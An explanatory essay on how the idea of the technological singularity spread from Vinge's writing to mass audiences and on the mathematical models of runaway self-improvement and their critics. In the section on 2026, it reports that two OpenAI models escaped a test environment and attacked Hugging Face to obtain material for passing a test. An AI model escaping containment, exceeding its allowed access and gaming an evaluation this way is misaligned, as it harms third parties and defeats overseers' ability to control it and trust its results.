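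Moravec and Kurzweil both expected machines to reach human-level intelligence some years after hardware matched the brain. Moravec expected home computers to match it before 2030, but in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that robots would have human intellectual abilities in 2040. Kurzweil expected the hardware in 2023 and the intelligence in 2029. They based their hardware dates on a century of prices, but had no comparable data for the years they added for software.

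## How did the idea spread from science fiction to a wide public?

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* became a bestseller in 2005, twenty-two years after Vinge first used the word "singularity" in print. In between, the idea spread through science-fiction magazines, Californian technology magazines, an email list and a handful of websites. Its audience was small for most of that time. Smart's *What is the Singularity?* (2001) guessed that only "a few tens of thousands" of people had come across it, mostly on the web. By contrast, nearly 600,000 people read a single essay on the subject by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026).

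The meaning of "singularity" changed as the word spread. Vinge meant that technology would create minds greater than human ones. Some later writers used the word for change too fast to follow, and others for a merger of people with machines.

### Science fiction

After Vinge's 1983 Omni column, the next example of the term in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction comes from "The Gentle Seduction", a story by the American writer Marc Stiegler in the April 1989 issue of Analog. Volunteers send in many of the dictionary's examples, so the six-year gap may be partly an accident. In the story, one character tells another that the singularity is a time when technology will change so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". He credits the idea to Vinge, whose name the magazine misprinted as "Vernor and Vinge".

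That sentence leaves out superhuman intelligence. Vinge thought people would fall behind because better minds would do the inventing. In Stiegler's version they fall behind because there is too much to keep up with, which is closer to Toffler's future shock. The story is more hopeful than the definition. Its heroine at first wants nothing to do with such a future, then accepts one modest improvement after another until she becomes something far beyond human. The publisher's description of Stiegler (1990), *The Gentle Seduction*, the collection named after the story, calls technology the "gentle seducer".

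Stiegler also wrote a nonfiction essay on the subject, "Hypermedia and the Singularity", which appeared in Analog in January 1989, three months before the story. Author Wars' *Hypermedia and the Singularity* lists it as a nominee for the magazine's award for best fact article. Programmers still remembered the story twenty-one years later, when Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for software developers, reprinted it as *Marc Stiegler's Gentle Seduction*.

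By 1994 the singularity had enough enthusiasts to be mocked. In the spring issue of *Science Fiction Eye*, an anonymous writer described an "illness" whose victims talked excitedly about the singularity, thought it pointless to work in "doomed" industries, and found microelectronics boring and genetic engineering obsolete. The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod treated the singularity as a political problem. His novel *The Stone Canal* (1996) includes a hopeful passage about the day "when we control the Singularity", as people had learned to control fire and lightning. Vinge, by contrast, had argued that nobody would be able to use a superhuman mind as a tool.

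### The Californian magazines

Vinge first presented his 1993 paper at a NASA symposium. A slightly changed version reached general readers that winter in *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine that grew out of Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*. In his introduction, Brand described Vinge as a novelist whom computer people already admired. He ranked Vinge's "True Names" with the novels *Neuromancer*, by Gibson, and *The Shockwave Rider*, by Brunner, among the stories that had inspired the people then building online networks, and noted that Vinge's latest novel had won the 1993 Hugo Award.

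A notice in the essay also helped it spread by allowing anyone to reproduce it for noncommercial purposes, provided that they copied the whole text, including the notice. Copies appeared on other people's websites, including one at Carnegie Mellon University. Because the copies had to be complete, many later readers could see Vinge's argument in his own words, along with his doubts and alternative outcomes.

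Wired gave its readers a shorter version of the idea in June 1995, in an interview with Vinge by Kevin Kelly, one of its editors, who had previously edited Whole Earth Review. According to the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, the headline said that Vinge believed "Machines are About to Rule the Human Race". In the interview, Vinge made only a conditional claim. The headline presented a possibility as imminent and a loss of predictability as a conquest. However, Vinge did compare the change to the rise of humans within the animal kingdom, so the editors did not invent the theme of domination.

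Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), which follows Brand and his associates from the late 1960s to the early years of *Wired*, offers one reason why such magazines welcomed the idea. Many young Americans of the 1960s thought of computers as tools of armies and bureaucracies. Turner argues that Brand's circle of engineers, writers and veterans of the commune movement helped recast computers as tools of personal freedom. Readers who had absorbed that view were used to the thought that small machines, rather than governments, would remake society.

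In *The Visioneers* (2013), Patrick McCray studies the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who designed space colonies, and Eric Drexler, who promoted nanotechnology. He presents their plans as a response to 1970s warnings that growth was approaching natural limits. An essay predicting that technology would soon pass every familiar boundary appealed to people who had spent years arguing against such limits.

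The same people also wrote for one another's publications. The cover of the summer issue of Whole Earth Review (1993), which Brand guest-edited, lists Kelly, the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling and the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, all of whom also contributed to Wired. This overlap explains how an essay could move quickly between magazines. The editors did not necessarily all welcome what Vinge predicted, and Brand in particular worried about the effects of technology that changed too fast.

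John Brockman, a New York literary agent, brought the idea to readers of popular science. His book *The Third Culture* (1995), in which scientists explained their own work to the public, included Hillis's chapter on being "close to the singularity". Brockman then put the chapter online on his website, Edge. Readers who met the word there learned it in Hillis's sense, which did not require a superhuman mind.

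### An email list, a teenager and an institute

The Extropians discussed the idea in the most detail. They were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Smart traces their outlook to the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, later known as FM-2030, whose three optimistic books of the 1970s came out in paperback in 1977 and 1978. On the group's email list, an economist, a roboticist and an amateur could argue as equals without waiting for a publisher.

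Members of the list could also question Vinge and criticise his idea in an organised discussion, whereas readers of Wired had met the singularity as one man's vision. In August 1998, Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, told the list that he had invited thirty-four people to write comments of up to 1,500 words on the idea, and that thirteen had done so. Vinge was to reply by 1 September, and then anyone could join a two-week debate.

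Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who taught himself about artificial intelligence, wrote the first version of his web essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, as a teenager, and later wrote "Plan to Singularity". He wanted to bring about the event Vinge had predicted, which Vinge thought people could influence but probably not prevent. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, fellow transhumanists. The institute later turned its attention to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

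The same spring, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped to set up to promote nanotechnology, held a conference called "Confronting Singularity". The subject now had its own organisations and events, but the people involved still disagreed about what the singularity was. Smart, who ran a website called Singularity Watch, defined it as the point at which technological change would become "effectively instantaneous" for unenhanced people. He placed it 20 to 140 years ahead, depending on which expert one believed. Vinge had chosen the word because he thought existing humans would necessarily be unable to understand events after the singularity, but Smart rejected that view.

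In 2001, four years before Kurzweil's bestseller, his website collected much of this material. It republished Vinge's 1993 essay and Smart's history in February, and excerpts from a popular book on the subject in July. Anyone online could then read several rival accounts of the singularity on one site.

### Three popular books

The excerpts came from *The Spike*, an early book about the singularity for general readers by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, first published in 1997. Broderick took his title from the graph of progress, which he imagined shooting almost straight up. He expected the upheaval "around 2050, or maybe even 2030".

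Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, describes a lecture Vinge gave to computer specialists in San Diego in February 1995. Vinge told them that some fans had formed a "2014 Club", and added with a smile that the exact date was 13 May. Broderick also quotes a much bolder enthusiast, Daniel Clemmensen, who expected people and machines linked through the internet to begin improving themselves in about 2006. Within a short time, Clemmensen wrote, "everything that can be known, will be known". His confident description of life after the singularity differed considerably from Vinge's view that nobody could see past it.

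Broderick was more careful than some of his sources. He rated ideas on a scale of "bogosity", his word for the amount of wishful thinking in them. He gave the flat Earth ten, cold fusion nearly nine and the approach to the singularity five. He pointed out that extending any curve into the future takes guesswork and faith.

Some of Broderick's examples were more dramatic than informative. The largest known prime number had 909,525 digits in January 1998, and the record prime of June 1999 had more than two million. Broderick calculated that this was like doubling the original number every eleven seconds for sixteen months, and he took the series of records as a sign that Moore's law was holding. But the work of finding a prime depends on its number of digits, which had only slightly more than doubled. The records also came from a project in which volunteers lent their computers over the internet,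 so more volunteers could raise the record even without faster chips.

Broderick's book also shows how little the idea had influenced official forecasting. In June 1996 the US Air Force published a 3,300-page study of six possible worlds of 2025. More than 200 people took part, and the guest speakers included Toffler and Kelly. Broderick complained that none of the six worlds contained a truly discontinuous technology. The planners had heard from the editor who interviewed Vinge, but still based their scenarios on terrorism, powerful corporations and the rise of an Asian superpower.

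Brand gave the singularity a chapter in *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999), his book about long-term thinking. He explained it as a metaphor from astrophysics that answers the question "What happens if our technology just keeps accelerating?" This wording made acceleration the subject, which suited a book about a slow clock. Vinge's singularity had depended on what the technology created, and he kept to that meaning. In January 2001 he told *Locus*, a science-fiction trade magazine, that the "fundamental reason" for the singularity was that technology creates something smarter than a human being.

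Kurzweil's 2005 book brought the idea to far more people and altered it again. Kahn (2026) notes in *Welcome to the singularity* that Kurzweil, like Vinge, expected artificial intelligence to exceed human intelligence, but also expected people to transcend "the limitations of our biological bodies and brain" by merging with computers. Vinge had listed very close links between people and computers as one of four routes to superhuman intelligence, while Kurzweil made the merger part of the singularity itself.

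In Stiegler's definition, change overwhelms everybody, and in Vinge's bleaker passages humans are to the new minds as animals are to humans. Kurzweil's readers, however, could hope to become new minds themselves. That hope probably added to his book's appeal, although sales figures don't show which of its ideas attracted people.

In 2011 The New Yorker attributed the term to Kurzweil rather than Vinge. It explained the singularity as "the 'Matrix' moment" when artificial intelligence becomes as strong as humankind or stronger, and didn't mention humans merging with machines. According to Fisher and Severini, in 2013 the researcher Anders Sandberg counted nine overlapping theories of the singularity.

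### Out of fashion

Fisher and Severini report that the singularity movement eventually went out of fashion, but its assumptions continued to influence people working on artificial intelligence. They think some of these people avoided the movement's vocabulary because Kurzweil's view of history seemed mystical.

In *The Merge* (2017), Altman wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to discuss the year in which humans and machines would merge, with most guesses between 2025 and 2075. "People used to call this the singularity," he added, but it now felt "uncomfortable and real enough" that many avoided naming it. He also thought the word wrongly implied a single moment, because he saw the merger as gradual and already a few years old, citing phones that directed what people did and social media feeds that determined how they felt.

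Both explanations may be right. Some people may have dropped the word because they found the prophecy embarrassing, and others because they found it frightening. Neither Altman nor Fisher and Severini measured how often people used the word.

Hudson (2017) replied to Altman that the singularity and the merger were different things. He understood the singularity to mean that machines would improve so fast that predicting the future became pointless. In Altman's merger, people's own intelligence might start to accelerate, which assumed that the machines would want to bring people along. Hudson was also fairly sure that the merger had not begun.

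### The word since 2024

Kurzweil has kept his version of the idea, and his 2024 book is titled *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*. In comments published in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* in November 2026, he described putting language and purpose into a machine as "a way of us expanding who we are" and said that people had already done this. On that view, a merger does not have to wait for implants or tiny robots in the brain, because people already extend themselves by building and using intelligent machines.

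Altman returned to the older word in June 2025 with *The Gentle Singularity*. He announced that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but found the result "much less weird than it seems like it should be". People had quickly become used to programs that could write, diagnose illnesses and produce computer code. In a singularity, he wrote, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least that anyone expects. He thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, even if life became wildly different in other ways.

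This removed his 2017 objection, because a singularity that "happens bit by bit" no longer implies a single moment. It also reversed the black hole metaphor, which Vinge and his readers had used to explain why nobody outside could see what lay ahead. Altman wrote as a traveller who had crossed the horizon and could describe the view. General relativity allows for this, since it predicts that someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special at the horizon. But the traveller could never get back out, which Altman did not discuss. His picture is closest to Stiegler's story, in which each step seems small to the person taking it, though he does not mention Stiegler.

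Altman kept the idea of feedback. He called the use of artificial intelligence in research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which systems help people build better systems but do not yet rewrite themselves. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, interpreted the essay's opening this way, describing the horizon as the point when artificial intelligence begins to improve itself.

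In 2026 several business leaders declared, for different reasons, that the singularity had begun. That spring Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, told an audience that it was "day 119 of the singularity", counting from 1 January. He recalled the remark the next day in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*. In an August letter to shareholders, quoted in *The silicon god delusion*, he and his brother John explained that they "simply saw a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the rate at which people were starting companies.

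Stripe had figures to support this. New sign-ups rose 50 per cent in a year, and the number of companies formed through its incorporation service more than doubled. Kahn also cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of census data, which found 20 per cent more one-person firms since 2025 but little change in the formation of larger ones. These numbers are good evidence that something had changed in business, but they don't show whether any machine was more intelligent than its users. The change Stripe called a singularity could therefore be real even if the one Vinge described never happened. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that Stripe thought private ownership suited such a consequential moment, which gave the company a practical reason to talk about one.

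In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took the idea back to fiction with a short story in his newsletter, *Import AI 458* (2026), about what a good singularity might look like. In October he told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. According to Kahn, Clark cited Vinge for the view that the singularity is the moment when artificial intelligence speeds up science to a pace people struggle to match. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said only that humanity was "in the foothills".

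Altman's remark that "we are now, like, in the singularity" came out in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get material that would help them pass the test. Elon Musk used almost the same words in response to a post that mentioned the attack. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined the term as the point at which AI can improve itself. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), however, the analyst Brian Jackson said that a singularity would require a system to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

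Sanders (2026) observes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. Altman, for example, said in June 2025 that humanity was past the event horizon and in July 2026 that it was in the singularity, but on a podcast released on 6 December 2026 he said it was "on the eve of the singularity".

His reasoning on that podcast was closer to Vinge's than it had been in the 2025 essay. He said that once models were much smarter than people, it would be hard to have a strong intuition about what they could do or how quickly. He wanted governments to limit how far machine intelligence could exceed human intelligence, so that people could "still understand and make good predictions about the future". He did not think the limit had to be permanent, because he expected people to get smarter too.

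## Does self-reinforcing progress lead to an infinite rate of change?

Broderick named his book after a graph that shoots almost straight up, and Hillis wrote of curves that soar towards an asymptote. Technology that helps to improve itself produces such a curve only if each advance helps the next strongly enough. A short equation shows how strong that effect must be.

### How strong the feedback has to be

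Suppose that x is the level of some technology, such as the speed of the best computer, and that its rate of improvement depends on x itself:

dx/dt = k × x^p

The left-hand side is the amount by which x rises per year. The constant k sets the starting pace, and the exponent p measures how much the existing technology contributes. If p is zero there is no feedback, and engineers add the same amount every year. If p is anything above zero, a higher x brings larger yearly gains, so the process is autocatalytic in Hillis's sense. For a quantity that starts at 1, the solutions are:

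- p below 1: x = (1 + (1 − p)kt)^(1/(1 − p)), which grows ever more slowly in percentage terms
- p equal to 1: x = e^(kt), which is exponential growth
- p above 1: x = (1 − (p − 1)kt)^(−1/(p − 1)), which is hyperbolic and reaches infinity when t = 1/((p − 1)k)

In the table k is 0.1, so every column starts out growing at 10 per cent a year.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
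| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 | infinite |
| 50 | 12 | 148 | 1,024 | – |
| 100 | 36 | 22,026 | infinite | – |

When p is 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years, the second 11.7 and the third 16.6. Feedback still makes the yearly gains bigger, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. When p is 2, the first doubling takes 5 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The columns for 1 and 1.1 differ by only about 5 per cent at year 10, but growth with p at 1.1 reaches infinity ninety years later, which never happens with p at 1.

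The same thing happens when progress comes in steps. Suppose that a machine takes two years to design a successor twice as fast, which therefore needs only one year to design the next. The following generations take six months, three months and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Each generation takes half of the remaining time, so infinitely many fit into the four years. The tenth takes about a day and a half, the twentieth two minutes, and the thirtieth a tenth of a second.

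However, shrinking generations are not enough by themselves to produce an infinite rate of change. If the first generation takes two years, and the second, third and fourth take a half, a third and a quarter as long as the first, and so on, the total time grows without limit. A hundred generations take a little over ten years. If each generation doubles the machine's speed, the speed follows a double exponential like Kurzweil's, which stays finite at every date.

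### Solomonoff's infinity point

Two years after Vinge's column in Omni, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out how long an intelligence explosion might take. Ray Solomonoff was an American researcher who studied how machines could learn general rules from examples. He used two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and artificial researchers, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. The first equation states that money buys more of them as computing gets cheaper, and the second that a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that the human community alone would double computing power per dollar every four years. Together the equations give

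dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term makes this a case of p = 2, so c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. R = 1 means spending enough, at constant prices, to match the capacity of the whole human community in one year. With that budget, Solomonoff calculated that c would reach infinity in 4.6 years. He got 11.1 years with a tenth of the budget and 21.5 with a hundredth, so cutting spending by 99 per cent delays the infinity by only about seventeen years. His equation actually gives about a tenth of a year less than each of his three figures.

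To estimate a date, he guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Matching the community would take ten thousand such machines, which would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million after forty years. If somebody then spent $10 million a year, the "infinity point" would follow about 11 years later, around 2036. The machines would also need a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take one to fifty years to develop.

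Solomonoff did not expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he predicted only that growth would be at least a hundredfold. Using a hundredfold increase rather than infinity barely changes the forecast date. In the 11-year case, the community doubles in size after about five years, reaches ten times its original size just before year 10, and passes a hundred times about six weeks before the equations reach infinity.

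Solomonoff's assumptions could also fail much earlier. He assumed that twice as many researchers would make computing improve twice as fast, but Bloom and colleagues later found that chip makers needed ever more researchers to keep the same pace. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff suggested that large machines would do better than his equation allowed. Human scientists share ideas through speech and writing, which carry very little information, while the parts of a large machine would have rapid access to everything in each other. A machine with ten times the capacity might therefore do much more than ten times as much science.

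### Computers that research their own successors

Yudkowsky gave a shorter version of the argument, which Hanson (1996) quoted in a reply on the Extropians' email list that November. Yudkowsky wrote that computer power doubles every two years, or more precisely every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. If the researchers are themselves computers, doubling their speed lets them do two years' work in one, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Computer power then "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". The day after Hanson's reply, Yudkowsky (1996) announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the list. A 2005 blog post, *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, quotes a passage with the same halving series, which gives 2021 as the date.

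This is p = 2 again, because computers twice as fast improve at twice the percentage rate. The figure of four years depends on the researchers speeding up only after each generation is finished. If they upgraded continuously, speed would become infinite after 2.9 years. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, used the continuous form with a doubling time of 18 months and calculated that this would happen 2.2 years after machines match their human designers.

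Hanson objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that a doubling takes two subjective years. Leitl (1996), another member of the list, denied that computer power was still doubling every two years. He thought computers were already in "the saturation zone", and pointed out that they were hardly getting faster at fetching data from memory. If Moravec was right that computing power per dollar was doubling every twelve months by the late 1990s, Leitl was too gloomy about the next few years.

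Hanson's second objection is stronger, because Yudkowsky counted the whole two years as thinking time. Suppose ten weeks of it went on manufacturing and could not be shortened. The generations would get shorter, but each would still take at least ten weeks, so infinitely many of them would take for ever. Any fixed delay in each generation, however brief, prevents an infinite rate of change. Progress could still be fast, since computers that doubled in speed every ten weeks would become more than thirty times faster each year.

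### Moravec's equations

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), Moravec modelled the handover from human to machine research. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and assumed that V = e^W, so that each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. If people work alone at a steady pace, W rises steadily and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the work, knowledge grows in proportion to V, and speed becomes infinite at a finite date. In the version he thought most realistic, people keep working while computers add more and more:

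dW/dt = 1 + V

V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

Time is negative here and counts up to the singularity at zero. V is also the ratio of the computers' contribution to the people's. If people working alone would double computer speed every two years, the formula gives these values:

| Time before the infinity | Computers' contribution, with people's as 1 |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.001 |
| 10 years | 0.03 |
| 4 years | 0.33 |
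| 2 years | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.4 |
| 1 month | 34 |

In this model, ten years before the runaway, computers are improving only about 3 per cent faster than they would if only people were working on them. An unremarkable growth rate is therefore poor evidence that no runaway is coming.

Moravec called the assumption that V = e^W "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of independent inventions, such as a better sorting method and a smaller transistor, whose benefits multiply. But new inventions often make old ones obsolete, and searching a growing body of knowledge may take more and more computing. He tried weaker assumptions and found to his surprise that the infinity was hard to eliminate. It remained even when V was only the square of W, as would happen if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. When V equalled W, growth became exponential.

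Moravec returned to the problem in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He showed that if x grows at a rate proportional to a power of x, any exponent above 1 makes x infinite at a finite date, which moves later as the exponent approaches 1. He also looked for the border between growth that stays finite and growth that does not. If x grows at the rate x(1 + log x), the result is a double exponential, which is finite at every date. If the rate is x(1 + log x)², x becomes infinite at t = 1. A logarithm rises so slowly that nobody could distinguish these two laws using a few decades of rough data. Kurzweil's curve is on the finite side of the border.

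On the Extropians' list in November 1999, Hal Finney, who had recently posted similar mathematics, doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. He was told in reply that such exercises in effect reinvented fifty years of economic research on growth. According to Kendiukhov, economists had mostly avoided explosive models, partly because they lacked evidence for them and partly because such models work only if returns do not diminish.

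### The population curve that ended on 13 November 2026

The best test of a hyperbolic forecast comes from demography. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve to them:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Textbook models assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his two colleagues in the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department argued that people are different because they communicate. They can form coalitions, until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition plays better. The growth rate per person would then rise with the size of the population. The fitted curve corresponds to p = 2.01.

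The formula matched the estimates to within about 7 per cent on average. The date on which it became infinite was uncertain by five and a half years either way, but the fitted value, 2026.87, falls on Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026).

The paper claimed that the forecast had grown steadily more reliable. Charlemagne could have used the same formula and the evidence of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But when extended into the past, the formula put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe, so even its inventors knew that it had to fail outside some range.

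The curve predicted the population well for three decades. Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up in Science titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to doomsday. After that, the curve rose much faster than the population. It passed 8 billion in 2003 and 26 billion in 2020, and reached 179 billion a year before doomsday. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026.*, calculates that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. On doomsday, the actual population was a little over 8 billion, up from about 3 billion in 1960.

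Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation, but the paper's last section calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would work like a thermostat and keep the population steady by reducing the average family to just over two children. Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't really believe in the outcome he had calculated. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* (2026) that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and meant to persuade people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. Birth rates fell without any central peoplo-stat.

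Writers who use such models do not usually take the infinity literally either. Kendiukhov defends it as marking the date of a change of regime, and Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, reads a singularity around 2040 as a transition to a "global brain" made up of people and the web. The population curve weakens this defence, because the change of regime turned out to be a slowdown that began long before the predicted date. Kendiukhov places the end of the hyperbolic trend at about 1970, more than fifty years early, although the total stayed close to the curve for another two decades. The predicted date was also less certain than its stated margin of error suggests. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the formula, a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

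### Harder problems, friction and the choice of scale

Hanson developed his doubts further in a 1998 discussion he organised on Vinge's idea. Designers tend to make the easiest improvements first, he wrote, whereas people who expect a runaway often imagine an engineer that redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter and assume that the next 1 per cent will be no harder to find. Teachers start with the most valuable concepts, so each further year of schooling eventually adds less to what a student can do. Average intelligence test scores rose throughout the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Better chip-design tools, he added, had not shortened the doubling time of Moore's law.

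The effect of diminishing returns depends on how fast the difficulty grows. In Yudkowsky's case, p is 2. If the work needed for each further percentage gain rises with the square root of x, p falls to 1.5, and in the table's terms the infinity moves from year 10 to year 20. If the work rises in proportion to x, faster machines only just keep up and growth is exponential, so the infinity disappears. If the work rises faster than that, progress slows down.

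Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives an example of diminishing returns steep enough to stop Good's intelligence explosion. Each improvement is half the size of the one before, so a machine that goes from 1 to 1.5 in the first generation never gets past 2. If the generations also halved in length, as in Yudkowsky's series, infinitely many would fit into four years, but at the end the machine would be only twice as good as at the start.

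In the 1998 discussion, Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, objected more generally that nothing works perfectly, so any singularity can be made finite by adding a "resistive term" to the equation, much as air resistance limits the speed of a falling body. He was thinking of glitches, power failures and supply shortages. This works only if the resistance grows faster than the driving force. Subtracting 0.05x from a growth rate of 0.1x² postpones the infinity from year 10 to about year 14. Subtracting 0.0001x³ instead removes it, and growth levels off at 1,000 times the starting value. But the curve follows the hyperbola closely until it has risen at least tenfold, so the early data would not show where growth would level off. Vinge replied that it would be interesting to see what form the resistance took, and that some barriers that look immovable may be misconceptions.

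Although Walsh, an artificial intelligence researcher in Sydney, expected superhuman machines within thirty or forty years, he also questioned what the curves measure. Exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a claim that intelligence will grow exponentially means little without a stated way to measure it. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) published a chart in which the ratings of chess programs rise in an almost straight line for more than thirty years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. But the rating is itself a kind of logarithm. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 per cent at any level of play, so a steady rise in a program's rating is also an exponential improvement in its odds against a fixed opponent.

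This objection works against exponential growth but not against hyperbolic growth. If x goes to infinity at year 10, its logarithm also goes to infinity at year 10, though less steeply. A scale with a maximum, such as a percentage score in an exam, would hide the infinity. Walsh noted, however, that many supporters of the singularity argue only for exponential growth.

In his replies to the 1998 commentaries, Vinge wrote that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity", and that he "certainly did not mean" it. What he did claim would be compatible with any of the finite curves, if it rises high enough.

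### What the returns to research imply

A forecaster cannot determine p from a growth curve alone because, as Kendiukhov points out, every candidate law can match today's growth rate with a suitable choice of k. The value of p depends on how much research the improved technology can do compared with how much harder the next improvement has become, so estimating it requires data on research effort as well as results.

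Bloom and colleagues measured an 18-fold rise in the number of chip researchers over 43 years. Over that time the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research effort than the last. Money and people supplied that increase. If computers did all the research instead, each doubling of computing power would have to increase the research done by 14 per cent to keep growth exponential. With a smaller increase, progress would slow down, and with a larger one, the doubling time would start to shrink.

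Solomonoff, Yudkowsky and Moravec all assumed a figure of 100 per cent, since twice the computing power would do twice the research. On that assumption, the chip data imply a p of about 1.8, and the infinity comes 3.6 years after computers take over, compared with 2.9 years when p is 2. If extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so that quadrupling their number only doubles their output, p is about 1.4 and the infinity comes after seven years. The threshold is 14 per cent in both cases. The increase in the difficulty of chip research was therefore too gradual to rule out a runaway by itself.

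These values apply to artificial intelligence only if AI research gets harder at a similar rate. Hanson's first reply to Yudkowsky also still applies, because doubling a computer's speed need not double the useful research it does. The values also depend on no generation having to wait for a human decision, an experiment or a factory.

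## Would the change be sudden, and would the world after it be unknowable?

A runaway that stays finite could still be over within weeks and could leave a world people cannot understand. Vinge suggested both in 1993. Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much to test such claims, so he limited his 1998 discussion to Vinge's version of the idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) lists the 34 people he invited. They included I. J. Good, Minsky, Moravec and Stent, but none of these four was among the thirteen who contributed. Vinge answered every comment in writing before the open debate on the Extropians' email list, which ran from 6 to 20 September.

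### Three claims under one name

A later anthology reprinted eight of the comments as *Vinge's Singularity Concept*, by David Brin and others. In one of them, Nick Bostrom pointed out that people used "the singularity" for at least three different things:

- Verticality: technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: someone creates superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: there is a date beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

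Vinge seemed to believe that superintelligence would arrive, that progress would become nearly vertical, and that people could not foresee what would follow. Bostrom could not tell which of these claims belonged to the definition of the singularity. If the first two came true but people could still foresee a good deal, either there had been no singularity, or there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature.

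Vinge replied that verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. His definition no longer included speed, and it treated unpredictability as a matter of degree. This position is much easier to defend than the 1993 paper's claim that the old rules might vanish in the blink of an eye.

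### More's surge

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, had no doubt that machines would one day match human intelligence, but he doubted the rest of Vinge's idea. Most people who heard the idea hesitated only over whether machines would reach that level.

More questioned whether superintelligence would follow quickly from human-level machines. He conceded that engineers could easily make such a machine think faster, but it would still have a limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to raise anyone above that level. A community of researchers can also divide up a problem and match the output of one very fast thinker. More concluded that speed would make no major difference without better ideas about intelligence, and that enormous improvements might take years,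 decades or even centuries.

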